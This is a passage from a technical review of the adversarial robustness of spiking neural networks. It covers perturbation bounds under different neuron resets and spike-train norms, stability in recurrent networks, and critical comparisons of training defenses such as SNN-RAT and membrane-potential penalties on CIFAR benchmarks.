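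The other argument is that more functions have a finite integral of their absolute value than of their square, which would allow a wider range of membrane potentials. This is true on a continuous interval, and the paper's example is $t^{-1/2}$ between 0 and 1. But a simulated SNN has finitely many neurons and time steps, so the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares are always finite. The case for penalising absolute values therefore depends on how accurate networks trained this way are under attack.

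## From membrane potential to output spikes

### Why layer bounds do not multiply

Each layer of a spiking network passes only spikes to the next, not membrane potentials. Tracing a perturbation through the network therefore requires knowing how a change in a neuron's potential changes its spikes.

In a conventional network this step is easy because the usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases the difference between two inputs. So if the first layer's weights stretch a perturbation by a factor of at most 3 and the second layer's by at most 2, the two layers together stretch it by at most 6.

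A spiking neuron has no such factor, because its step function has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a threshold of 1, potentials of 0.999 and 1.001 differ by 0.002, but their outputs differ by 1, 500 times as much. The L2-gain bound on MPPD covers only the map from a layer's input spikes to its potentials. Chaining the bound through two layers would also require a finite constant for the map from potentials to output spikes.

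The output spikes stay the same if the perturbation can never carry a potential across the threshold, as Zhang and colleagues assume for their navigation network. In general, some spikes will change, so we need to bound how far apart the original and perturbed spike trains can get.

### Distances between spike trains

The answer depends on how one measures the distance. In the following example, a neuron with no leak, a threshold of 1 and the reset to zero receives a constant input of 0.3 in the clean run and 0.4 in the perturbed run. The table lists the steps up to step 12 at which either run fires.

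| Step | Clean run (0.3) | Perturbed run (0.4) | Clean count so far | Perturbed count so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | spike | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | spike | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | | spike | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | spike | | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | | spike | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | spike | spike | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The trains differ at five of the 12 steps, so their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The total counts differ by one, and the running counts never differ by more than one. Over a longer run the difference in counts grows, because the second neuron fires more often. It is 2 at step 15 and 10 at step 120.

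The contrast is clearer with small delays. If ten well-separated spikes each arrive one step late, the spike trains differ at 20 time steps, but their running counts never differ by more than one.

Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, ask for a distance with this second kind of behaviour. Small delays, a little added noise or a slightly different threshold should leave two trains close, however many spikes they contain. To find one, they look at which inputs leave a neuron silent. Their neuron can also send negative spikes, when its potential falls to $-1$, so it stays silent exactly when the leaky running total of its input stays between $-1$ and 1. The largest absolute value of that total is a norm:

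$$\|a\|_A = \max_{n}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda^{\,n-j} a_j\Big|.$$

Without a leak, this norm is the discrete form of the Alexiewicz norm, which dates from 1948. Moser and Lunglmayr adapt it to neurons with a leak. When $\lambda = 1$, the norm of the difference between two spike trains equals the largest gap between their running counts.

The sum inside the norm $\|d\|_A$ obeys the recursion $m[t] = \lambda m[t-1] + d[t]$, so if $d$ is the change in a neuron's weighted input, the norm equals the largest absolute value $M$ that MPPD reaches. With the right kind of reset, $M$ bounds the change in the output, although the last section showed that it does not bound the change in the real membrane potential.

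The norm ignores how long a difference lasts. A single spike is at distance 1 from the original whether it arrives one step late or 100 steps late. This makes the norm a poor measure for networks that code information in the timing of spikes.

### The neuron as a quantizer

The right reset is a version of reset by subtraction that Moser and Lunglmayr call reset-to-mod. The neuron subtracts as many whole thresholds as its potential contains and sends a spike of that size. With a threshold of 1, a potential of 2.7 produces a spike of size 2 and leaves 0.7. Ordinary reset by subtraction gives the same result as long as the potential never reaches 2.

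Write $a$ for the weighted input and $b$ for the output, with the threshold equal to 1. Each step multiplies the stored potential by $\lambda$, adds $a$ and subtracts $b$, so the potential left after the reset is

$$u[t] = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lambda^{\,t-j}(a_j - b_j).$$

This remainder always lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, so $\|a - b\|_A < 1$. The neuron works like rounding, replacing an arbitrary input with a train of integer-valued spikes less than one threshold away in this norm. The potential is the current rounding error.

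Applying this to the clean and perturbed runs and using the triangle inequality gives

$$M - 2 \;\le\; \|\tilde b - b\|_A \;\le\; M + 2.$$

Moser and Lunglmayr call this a quasi-isometry, meaning that the neuron preserves distances up to a constant. The constant matters for small attacks, because the upper bound stays near 2 even when $M$ is close to zero. By the same reasoning, raising the threshold from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $2+\varepsilon$.

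Without a leak, the bound is tighter. By their Lemma 2, if $M \le 1$, the running totals of the two outputs never differ by more than 1. For larger $M$, the limit is $M$ rounded up to a whole number. With positive inputs, the bound of 1 holds because the running output is the whole-number part of the running input, and if two numbers differ by at most 1, so do their whole-number parts.

The result also holds for an ordinary neuron that subtracts the threshold and sends at most one positive spike per step, whatever the signs of its inputs. Let $X$ be the running total of the input and $k$ the running spike count. At each step the neuron fires if $X - k \ge 1$. Two facts about this rule are enough:

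- If one run's $X$ is at least as large as the other's at every step, its count never falls behind. The lower run can catch up, but when the counts are level, any step that makes it fire makes the other fire too.
- Adding a whole number $N$ to $X$ at every step and starting $k$ at $N$ instead of zero leaves $X - k$ unchanged, so the neuron fires at the same steps.

If the perturbed total never exceeds the clean total by more than $N$, the perturbed spike count never exceeds the clean count by more than $N$, and the same holds with the two swapped. This covers networks that reset by subtracting the threshold and set $\lambda = 1$. The bound applies directly to spike counts, which some classifiers use as votes.

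The reset to zero has no such guarantee. A neuron without a leak that receives 0.5 per step fires every second step, or 30 times in 60 steps. If the input drops to 0.4999, the potential after two steps is only 0.9998, so the neuron needs a third step and fires 20 times. The counts differ by 10 even though $M$ is 0.006, and the gap keeps growing in longer runs. With reset by subtraction, the counts would be 30 and 29. A leak doesn't prevent the jump, which at $\lambda = 0.99$ occurs between inputs of 0.5026 and 0.5025. The reset to zero happened to keep the running counts close in the example with inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, but in general it discards potential without converting it into spikes.

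Moser and Lunglmayr found the same in simulations. They sent trains of 50 spikes with random sizes between $-2$ and 2 through neurons with each of the three resets, 100 times per setting. Only reset-to-mod always kept the rounding error below one threshold. With trains of 100 to 500 spikes, the error under that reset stayed below the threshold in the Alexiewicz norm but grew with train length in the Euclidean norm. In an example with a small input delay, however, the other two resets produced smaller differences than reset-to-mod.

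### What a leak adds

For a neuron with a leak, Moser and Lunglmayr's Theorem 3 states

$$\|\tilde b - b\|_A \;\le\; \gamma\,\lceil M \rceil,$$

where $\lceil M \rceil$ is $M$ rounded up. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 if the neuron has no leak or forgets everything at each step, and lies between 2 and 3 for every leak in between. They call the bound "Lipschitz-style", but it differs from a true Lipschitz bound in one crucial respect. Because of the rounding, the right-hand side does not shrink to zero with the perturbation.

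The jump from 1 to at least 2 means that an arbitrarily weak leak can make the worst case about twice as bad. In their three-step example, the clean inputs are $-1.5$, $1$ and $1.5$, and the perturbation adds $1$, $-1$ and $1$, so $M = 1$.

- **Without a leak**, the clean neuron sends $-1$, 0 and 2, since its potential at step 3 is exactly 2. The perturbed neuron sends 0, 0 and 2. The outputs differ by a single spike.
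- **With $\lambda = 0.99$**, the clean potential at step 3 is 1.99995, so the clean neuron sends 1 instead of 2. The perturbed neuron still sends 2. The outputs now differ at steps 1 and 3, and the distance is $0.99^2 + 1 = 1.98$.

Moser and Lunglmayr conjecture that $\gamma$ is exactly 2 and leave the question open. It is 2, and the proof is short. Let $D[t]$ be the leaky running total of $\tilde b - b$. Subtracting the formula for $u[t]$ in the two runs gives

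$$\tilde u[t] - u[t] = m[t] - D[t].$$

Suppose $D[t]$ were larger than $M + 1$ at some step. Then $\tilde u$ would be more than 1 below $u$. Both remainders lie between $-1$ and 1, so $\tilde u$ would be negative and $u$ positive. A neuron with a negative remainder has not just sent a positive spike, and one with a positive remainder has not just sent a negative spike. $D$ therefore cannot have risen at that step and must already have been above $M+1$ one step earlier. Repeating the argument leads back to the start of the run, where $D$ was zero, which is a contradiction. Swapping the two runs rules out values below $-(M+1)$. Hence

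$$\|\tilde b - b\|_A \;\le\; M + 1.$$

Since $M+1$ is at most $2\lceil M\rceil$ for any $M$ above zero, $\gamma$ is at most 2. The three-step example comes arbitrarily close to 2 as the spikes get closer together in time. The new bound also halves the constant in the upper inequality of the quasi-isometry. No smaller constant is possible, since an arbitrarily small perturbation can add a whole spike. The proof also works without negative spikes if the potential never reaches twice the threshold, and in that case it covers the ordinary LIF neuron with reset by subtraction.

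### Bounds for a whole network

To extend the bound to several layers, Moser and Lunglmayr alternately multiply the distances from the previous layer by the absolute values of the weights and apply the bound for a single neuron. But their Theorem 4 rounds in the wrong place. Theorem 3 gives $\gamma\lceil x\rceil$ for a neuron whose input changes by $x$, while Theorem 4 uses $\lceil\gamma x\rceil$, which can be smaller.

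A single neuron with $\lambda = 0.5$ and an input weight of 0.1 is a counterexample. Its weighted input is 0.95 at step 1 and 0.92 at step 5 in the clean run, and 1.05 and 1.01 in the perturbed run. The clean neuron never fires because its potential reaches only 0.979 at step 5, while the perturbed neuron fires at both steps. The distance between the outputs is $0.5^4 + 1 = 1.0625$. The perturbation has norm 1 before weighting, so with $\gamma = 2$ the formula bounds this distance by $\lceil 2 \times 0.1 \times \lceil 2\rceil\rceil = \lceil 0.4 \rceil = 1$. Without a leak, $\gamma$ is 1, the two expressions agree, and the theorem holds.

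The single-neuron bound $M + 1$ yields a valid replacement. If $B_j^{(k-1)}$ bounds the distance for neuron $j$ in layer $k-1$, then

$$B_i^{(k)} = \sum_j \big|w_{ij}^{(k)}\big|\, B_j^{(k-1)} + 1$$

bounds it for neuron $i$ in the next layer. Neurons that the perturbation cannot reach have a bound of zero.

The small three-layer network in Moser and Lunglmayr's simulations shows how the bound grows. Two inputs feed two neurons in layer 1, and every weight in that layer is 1 except the one from the second input to the second neuron, which is 2. Layer 2 has three neurons. The first receives the first layer-1 neuron's output with weight $0.5$, the second receives each layer-1 output with weight $0.5$, and the third receives the second layer-1 neuron's output with weight $-0.5$. A single output neuron adds all three layer-2 outputs with weight 1.

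Suppose the perturbation of the first input is so small that we can neglect its size. The table gives the bound for each neuron.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, rounding up | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Leak, using $M+1$ | 1, 1 | 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 6 |
| Leak, using $2\lceil M\rceil$ | 2, 2 | 2, 4, 2 | 16 |

The bound does not depend on how small the perturbation is, because each layer adds a rounding error that the next layer's weights can amplify. The bound quickly becomes useless in networks of realistic size. A neuron with a 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 incoming weights. If their average absolute value is 0.05, they sum to 28.8, so an uncertainty of one spike in every input becomes an uncertainty of 29.8 spikes at the output. This is more than the eight spikes that a neuron limited to one spike per step can send over eight time steps.

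### Networks with continuous spike times

A different way around the threshold is to restrict the network so that a small change in its input only shifts spikes in time and never adds or removes them. In Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Stable learning using spiking neural networks equipped with affine encoders and decoders*, every neuron fires exactly once, and the time of that spike is its output. An incoming spike at time $t_u$ starts a contribution to the potential that rises in a straight line:

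$$P(t) = \sum_u w_u \max(t - t_u - \tau_u,\, 0).$$

The neuron fires when $P$ reaches 1. The delay $\tau_u$ is fixed, and all weights $w_u$ are positive. A linear encoder converts the image into spike times for the first layer, and a linear decoder converts the last layer's spike times into scores.

Neuman and colleagues show that if one weight is negative, a small shift in an input spike can cause a large shift in the output spike. A neuron receives three spikes, with weights 1, $-1$ and 1, at about times 0, 1 and 2, with zero delays. After the first spike, the potential rises at rate 1 and would reach the threshold at time 1. If the inhibitory spike arrives at $1 + \varepsilon$, the neuron has already fired at time 1. If it arrives at $1 - \varepsilon$, the potential stays at $1 - \varepsilon$ until the third spike, and the neuron fires at $2 + \varepsilon$. Shifting one input by $2\varepsilon$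 therefore moves the output by more than 1.

With positive weights, the potential keeps rising once it has started, so it always crosses the threshold with a positive slope. A leak would reintroduce the problem even without inhibition, because the potential could peak just below the threshold and then fall.

The proof of continuity resembles the argument for spike counts above. Delaying every incoming spike by $c$ delays the output by exactly $c$, and delaying only some of them never makes the output earlier. If an attack moves each incoming spike by at most $c$ in either direction, the output must therefore lie between the outputs for "all $c$ early" and "all $c$ late":

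$$|\tilde t_v - t_v| \le \max_u |\tilde t_u - t_u|.$$

Each neuron thus has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the largest timing shift. Here layer bounds do multiply, and since the product of ones is one, a network of 100 layers has the same bound as a network with a single layer. Only the encoder and decoder contribute to the final constant. Theorem 13 bounds the change in the scores by

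$$\sqrt{d_0\, d_{out}}\;\|W_{in}\|_F\,\|W_{out}\|_F\,\|x - \tilde x\|_\infty,$$

where $d_0$ is the number of pixels, $d_{out}$ the number of neurons in the last spiking layer, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries.

This constant is larger than necessary because the proof uses Euclidean norms. The largest row sum of absolute weights can replace it, since that sum directly limits how much a matrix can increase the largest entry of a vector. For an encoder that copies a 784-pixel image unchanged, the published factor $\sqrt{d_0}\,\|W_{in}\|_F$ is $28 \times 28 = 784$, while the row sum is 1. With that encoder, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ cannot shift any spike in the network by more than 0.031 time units, so no score changes by more than 0.031 times the decoder's largest row sum. Neuman and colleagues do not compare their bound with the gaps between class scores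 or test their networks under attack.

The restriction has several drawbacks. Within the spiking network, delaying an input spike can never make an output spike earlier, so any such relation has to come from negative weights in the encoder or decoder. The neuron also has no leak, so the effect of an incoming spike doesn't decay before the neuron fires. Neuman and colleagues prove that these networks can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but acknowledge that the networks need significantly more parameters than deep conventional networks to match their expressive capacity. No neuromorphic platform offered this neuron model when they wrote, though they expect integrate-and-fire circuits with negligible leak could approximate it. Their network reached a median accuracy of 96.75% on MNIST and 87.81% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The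 MNIST error of 3.25% compares with 0.42% for the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues, though the architectures differ in more than the neuron model.

In a test where networks had to imitate a small conventional network, the model learned faster and more steadily with only positive weights than with weights of both signs. Neuman and colleagues also cite work by Klos and Memmesheimer on a neuron whose potential accelerates towards the threshold. This neuron depends continuously on its parameters without this restriction.

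### Recurrent networks

A changed spike in a feedforward network affects only later layers, but in a recurrent network its effects can return to the neuron that sent it and may build up for as long as the network runs. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly in models of brain circuits with random rather than trained connections.

Between spikes, the leak makes all potentials decay towards the same resting level, so differences between two runs shrink, and a spike that adds the same amount to both runs leaves the difference unchanged. Catsigeras and Guiraud (2010), in *Integrate and Fire Neural Networks, Piecewise Contractive Maps and Limit Cycles*, show why this is not enough to keep the runs close. They study identical LIF neurons in continuous time with the reset to zero. They describe the network by its return map, which takes the state just after one firing event to the state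 just after the next. The map is continuous as long as the same set of neurons fires, but it generally jumps when a small change in the state alters that set.

The return map can increase distances even between jumps. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the potentials drift towards a level of 2. One neuron starts at 0.80 and the others at 0. When the first neuron fires, the others have reached 0.333. If the first neuron starts at 0.81, it fires sooner, and the others have reached only 0.319. The difference grows from 0.010 to 0.014, even though the leak shrinks every difference at a constant rate, because the map compares the two runs at their own firing times, which differ.

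Catsigeras and Guiraud prove that for some networks with excitatory neurons, no choice of norm removes this expansion. If the connections are strong enough and the network is not purely excitatory, they find a metric in which the map is piecewise contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together if both lead the same neurons to fire. The stable trajectories of such a network end up in repeating cycles. The theorem does not cover pairs of states on opposite sides of a jump. Catsigeras and Guiraud note that a weak form of chaos may remain because states sensitive to tiny changes coexist with the stable ones.

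Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2009), in *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, obtain a stronger result for networks in which all connections are inhibitory and spikes take some time to travel. They compare two runs in which the same events happen in the same order at slightly different times, and measure each neuron's difference as a shift in time. When a neuron fires, the spike inherits its shift. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron's new shift is

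$$\text{new shift} = c \times \text{own shift} + (1 - c) \times \text{shift of the arriving spike}.$$

For an LIF neuron with potential $V$ and a leak rate of 1 that drifts towards a level $I$ and receives an inhibitory jump of size $q$, their formula for $c$ gives approximately

$$c = \frac{I - V}{I - V + q}$$

when the shifts are small. This lies between 0 and 1, so the new shift is a weighted average of two old ones and cannot be larger than both. The largest shift in the network therefore never grows. With $I = 4$ and $q = 0.2$, values taken from one of their simulated networks, and $V = 0.5$, $c$ is 0.946. A neuron that was one time unit late is then 0.946 units late after a punctual spike arrives.

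An excitatory spike has $q < 0$, which makes $c$ greater than 1. With $q = -0.2$, the weights become 1.06 and $-0.06$. If the neuron is one unit late and the arriving spike one unit early, the neuron ends up 1.12 units late, so the weights amplify the timing errors instead of averaging them.

Jahnke and colleagues conclude that such inhibitory networks are stable even though their spiking looks random. After a long irregular phase, the activity settles into a repeating pattern. The network remains stable when they replace a few inhibitory connections with excitatory ones or slow the synapses slightly, but becomes chaotic when these changes are larger.

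### Stable to small disturbances, unstable to larger ones

The proof by Jahnke and colleagues applies only while the order of events stays the same. If the order changes, a small difference in starting potential can determine which of two strongly inhibiting neurons fires. Suppose both potentials drift towards 2, with a threshold of 1 and a reset to zero, and each spike lowers the other neuron's potential by 1.5. If neuron A starts at 0.50 and neuron B at 0.49, A fires first and pushes B down to about $-0.51$. A then reaches the threshold first again, and B never fires. Raising B's starting value by 0.005 doesn't change this, but raising it by 0.02 puts B ahead, and then only B fires.

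In large networks, a change of order can have further consequences. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, found that random networks of inhibitory LIF neurons are stable to infinitesimal disturbances, but that adding or removing a single spike, or even a single synapse failing to transmit one, makes two runs separate exponentially fast. They picture the space of network states as filled with tangled "flux tubes", where nearby states within a tube converge on one trajectory and states in neighbouring tubes move apart exponentially.

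This helps reconcile the stability result with earlier work on chaos in such circuits. As Jahnke and colleagues recount, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found in the 1990s that networks of binary neurons are extremely chaotic. The smallest possible disturbance in a binary network flips a neuron's state, so there is no equivalent of the tiny timing shift that an inhibitory LIF network can absorb.

The tubes narrow as the network grows, and their width goes to zero in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Monteforte and Wolf conclude that even infinitesimal disturbances would then be unstable. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) identifies the tube walls through collision events and derives the distribution of tube sizes from them.

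The usefulness of a Lyapunov certificate against an attack depends on the width of the tube. An inhibitory network can meet the definition of Lyapunov stability with a radius $r$ far smaller than any realistic attack. It can also have a negative Lyapunov exponent with such a small radius, because a negative exponent means only that infinitesimally close trajectories approach each other on average and gives no radius. A local certificate is therefore useful against an attack only if it comes with a lower bound on $r$ that holds in the worst direction, since the attacker chooses the direction.

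A rough calculation suggests that the radius may be very small in an image classifier. A network with 100,000 neurons and eight time steps compares a potential with the threshold 800,000 times. If those potentials were independent and spread evenly between 0 and a threshold of 1, the one closest to the threshold would typically be about 0.000001 below it. By comparison, in the earlier example of a 3×3 filter, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ could change a first-layer neuron's input by up to 0.085 at every step.

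## Training spiking networks to damp perturbations

The bounds for deep spiking networks are too loose to certify an image classifier, but they suggest quantities worth keeping small, such as the weights or the change in the membrane potentials. Several training methods aim to keep these small and are then tested with attacks. SNN-RAT and two penalties on membrane potentials add a term to the training loss, while HoSNN changes the neuron model.

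All of these methods work best with adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify images that are altered at each training step to fool its current version. A fair test therefore compares a method with adversarial training alone, at the same strength and under the same attacks.

### Limiting the weights

Jianhao Ding, the lead author of the MPPD paper, introduced SNN-RAT with other colleagues in 2022. The last three letters stand for regularized adversarial training. The analysis behind it concerns the distance between a layer's clean and perturbed spike trains:

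$$\text{STD} = \sqrt{\sum_{t} \|s[t] - \tilde s[t]\|^2}$$

A spike difference $\Delta s$ changes the next layer's input by $W\Delta s$, whose norm is at most $\|W\|\,\|\Delta s\|$. Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and $\|\Delta s\|^2$ is the number of changed spikes. SNN-RAT limits $\|W\|$ by pushing the weight matrices towards orthogonality, as Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) describe in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1.

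That takes the perturbation from one layer's spikes to the next layer's potentials, but not across the threshold. A spike can only change if the potential moves by at least its distance from the threshold. If every clean potential in a layer stayed at least $\kappa$ away from the threshold, each changed spike would contribute at least $\kappa^2$ to the sum of squared potential changes, so

$$\text{STD} \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\Delta v\|_{L_2}.$$

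With $\kappa = 0.1$, crossing the threshold could still multiply the perturbation by ten in each layer. Ordinary training doesn't enforce any distance between potentials and the threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that small perturbations mainly change whether a neuron spikes when its potential is already near the threshold. Smaller weights reduce $\Delta v$ but don't by themselves move potentials away from the threshold.

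In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) let a neuron send several spikes within a short window, so that a small change in potential can alter the size of a burst instead of switching the neuron on or off. They also penalize weights differently depending on whether the neuron is active. They report better accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 than comparable spiking and conventional networks, although they describe directly coded SNNs in general as still less robust to attacks than conventional networks.

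The published SNN-RAT network is a spiking version of VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, and was adversarially trained with $\epsilon = 2/255$. On CIFAR-10 it correctly classifies 90.74% of clean images, 45.23% under FGSM and 21.16% under 7-step PGD, with both attacks at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Retests with the surrogate used in training give similar figures. Özdenizci and Legenstein measured 45.01% under FGSM, and Geng and Li (2023), in *HoSNNs*, obtained 39.69% under FGSM and 20.14% under 7-step PGD with a different architecture. Later experiments that switch the weight penalty on and off show how much it contributes to these results.

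### Penalizing the change in potential

The method of Ding and colleagues penalizes the perturbation inside the network directly. At each training step it creates an attacked version of the image, runs both versions through the network and records the inputs to the last spiking layer. It subtracts one set of inputs from the other and passes the difference through the MPPD recursion. The penalty is the sum of the squares of the resulting values $m_i[t]$ over all neurons and time steps:

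$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde x, y) + \rho \sum_i \sum_t m_i[t]^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gain theorem motivates the penalty, but the penalty is a measurement, not a bound. It covers one layer and only the perturbation that the training attack found.

Since the penalty uses MPPD, it also ignores the reset in that layer. This would be exact for parallel spiking neurons, on which the burst network builds, because they have no reset, which lets a computer process all time steps at once. Their potential is a weighted sum of past inputs, so the difference in potential between two runs is the same weighted sum of the input differences. Ding and colleagues test the penalty only on neurons that reset.

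They also replace the ordinary LIF neuron with a dynamic one, which multiplies the leak factor by a trainable number $a[t]$ for each layer and time step:

$$v[t] = \lambda\, a[t]\, u[t-1] + \sum_j w_j s_j[t]$$

In principle, training can lower the gain through the leak as well as the weights. However, the trained leak factors stay close to 1, and the appendix reports that they are larger with the penalty than without it. (The appendix compares $\rho = 1$ with $\rho = 1$, one of which is evidently a slip for $\rho = 0$.) A larger factor makes the neuron forget less, which raises the gain. If the penalty improves robustness, it doesn't seem to do so by strengthening the leak.

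In the experiments, the training attack takes a small random step and then an FGSM step with $\epsilon = 4/255$. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG11 with dynamic LIF neurons under PGD with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The weight penalty comes from SNN-RAT.

| PGD steps | Adversarial training only | With weight penalty | With potential penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30.57% | 34.83% | 38.68% | 40.30% |
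| 10 | 29.06% | 32.01% | 37.55% | 37.53% |
| 20 | 28.53% | 29.98% | 37.08% | 35.25% |
| 40 | 28.00% | 28.63% | 36.41% | 33.93% |

The potential penalty raises accuracy under attack by about 8 points however long the attack runs, but lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points. The weight penalty's benefit shrinks from 4.3 points at seven steps to 0.6 at 40, which suggests that it mostly slows the attack. Ding and colleagues say that combining both penalties works best overall. The combination is slightly better than the potential penalty alone under 10-step Auto-PGD, but 2.5 points worse at 40 steps.

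The paper's text overstates the results in one place, where it reports "PGD" accuracies of 49.02% for VGG11 and 56.71% for a wide residual network, WRN16, compared with 45.23% for SNN-RAT. All three are FGSM accuracies, and the first two are both for VGG11. The correct accuracies under 7-step PGD with both penalties are 40.30% for VGG11 and 38.78% for WRN16, compared with 21.16% for SNN-RAT. VGG11 reaches 34.83% with the weight penalty alone, so most of its lead does not come from the potential penalty. That 34.83% is presumably due in large part to training against an attack twice as strong.

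The gain of 8 points is also unusual among their results. With adversarial training and no weight penalty, the potential penalty changes accuracy under 7-step PGD as follows:

| Network and dataset | Without potential penalty | With potential penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 30.57% | 38.68% |
| WRN16, CIFAR-10 | 33.70% | 36.21% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 27.28% | 28.33% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 16.61% | 16.80% |
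| WRN16, CIFAR-100 | 15.20% | 16.22% |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in 100 classes, and VGG5 is a smaller relative of VGG11. The paper reports only one number for each setting, so readers can't tell whether a 1-point gain exceeds the variation between training runs.

The VGG5 experiments also test the effects of the penalty and the new neuron separately. Without the penalty, ordinary LIF neurons reach 27.54%, slightly better than dynamic ones. The dynamic neuron mainly helps preserve clean accuracy when the penalty is strong. At $\rho = 2$, clean accuracy falls to 64.62% with ordinary neurons but stays at 85.15% with dynamic ones. Penalizing differences in potential works better than penalizing differences in firing rate (27.80%) or the spike distance (26.82%), but only by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

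### Absolute values instead of squares

Lai and colleagues keep the procedure but use their TV-ℓ1 form, $\sum_i \sum_t |m_i[t]|$, as the penalty. Their total-variation argument for it fails, but the change does affect training. The derivative of $m^2$ is $2m$, so the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the difference, while the derivative of $|m|$ is $1$ or $-1$, so its size stays constant until the difference reaches zero.

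They also rerun the squared penalty. The next table gives their results for adversarial training without the weight penalty, first under 7-step PGD and then under AutoAttack.

| Network and dataset | No potential penalty | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 35.52% / 16.39% | 34.51% / 19.75% | 42.84% / 23.04% |
| WRN16, CIFAR-10 | 33.00% / 19.46% | 35.65% / 21.34% | 39.04% / 22.92% |
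| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 19.95% / 8.56% | 16.44% / 8.45% | 20.57% / 11.59% |
| WRN16, CIFAR-100 | 20.11% / 6.47% | 16.85% / 8.75% | 20.00% / 9.14% |

Ding and colleagues reported that the squared penalty improved robustness by 8 points under PGD. When Lai and colleagues reran this setting, the penalty reduced robustness by 1 point under PGD but improved it by 3.4 under AutoAttack. Their rerun isn't an exact replication, because they trained against a stronger attack, with $\epsilon = 6/255$ instead of $4/255$, and started with a learning rate ten times smaller. Their network without a penalty was already 5 points more robust under PGD than Ding and colleagues' was. Perhaps the squared penalty partly makes up for a weak training attack and so helps less when the attack is strong. Testing this would require varying only the training attack.

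The absolute penalty does better, improving accuracy under AutoAttack in all four settings by 2.7 to 6.7 points, though it makes almost no difference under PGD on CIFAR-100. It is unclear whether the improvement comes from using absolute values or from a stronger penalty. Both penalties have a coefficient of 1, but the absolute penalty has the larger derivative for any difference smaller than 0.5. Strength does matter, since in a test with VGG5, accuracy under 7-step PGD rose from 30.99% without the absolute penalty to 33.35% at a coefficient of 1 and 34.69% at 2.5. Lai and colleagues don't vary the coefficient of the squared penalty in the same way.

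Some of the AutoAttack figures look unreliable. In the VGG5 test, accuracy under AutoAttack is 25.02% at a coefficient of 3, 13.59% at 3.5 and 22.34% at 4, while accuracy under PGD barely changes. The 11-point drop between neighbouring settings is larger than any gain in the table. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs in 200 classes, are more clearly inconsistent. VGG11 networks trained with random noise score between 10.59% and 12.31% under AutoAttack but only 2.0% to 2.8% under 10-step Auto-PGD. Since AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, a correct run should not give a figure five times as high.

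In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) penalize the gradient of the network with respect to the image so that few pixels influence the output. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, which uses VGG11 on CIFAR-10, this method is nearly as accurate under AutoAttack as the absolute penalty (22.87% against 23.04%) and has higher clean accuracy (88.98% against 86.11%). However, it takes 34 hours to train instead of 10.

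### Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack

Both groups also train with Gaussian noise in place of adversarial perturbations, so that the penalty compares the clean image with a randomly disturbed one. This hardly improves robustness, which suggests that keeping the potentials close is not enough. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, the squared penalty raises the accuracy of VGG11 on CIFAR-10 from 11.30% to 15.24% under FGSM, but only from 0.18% to 0.23% under 7-step PGD. Lai and colleagues find an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack both without a penalty and with the squared penalty, and 0.29% with the absolute penalty.

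Random noise rarely points in the directions that most increase the loss. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the sum of each pixel's gradient $g_i$ times the change in that pixel. FGSM gives each change the same sign as its gradient, so the terms add up to $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. A CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ pixel values. If their gradients are all equal in size, FGSM changes the loss $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as much as the noise typically does.

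Liu and colleagues found the same gap in a trained spiking VGG11, which withstood even large random changes but failed under small adversarial ones. A penalty based on random noise therefore corrects little, because the noise barely disturbs the network in the directions an attacker would use.

The penalties contribute less than adversarial training does. For VGG11 with dynamic LIF neurons on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raises accuracy under 7-step PGD from 0.09% to 30.57%. The squared penalty adds at best another 8 percentage points, and it added nothing in the later rerun. Adversarial training supplies the harmful perturbation directions, and the penalty can at most help the network make better use of them.

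### Neurons that adjust their thresholds

Geng and Li take their inspiration from homeostasis, the tendency of living tissue to return to a normal level of activity. They first train an ordinary LIF network on clean images and record each neuron's average potential at each time step, $u^*(t)$, over the training set. They then build a second network, HoSNN, in which every neuron continually compares its potential with this stored reference and adjusts its threshold:

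$$\frac{dV_{th}}{dt} = \theta\, e(t), \qquad e(t) = u(t) - u^*(t)$$

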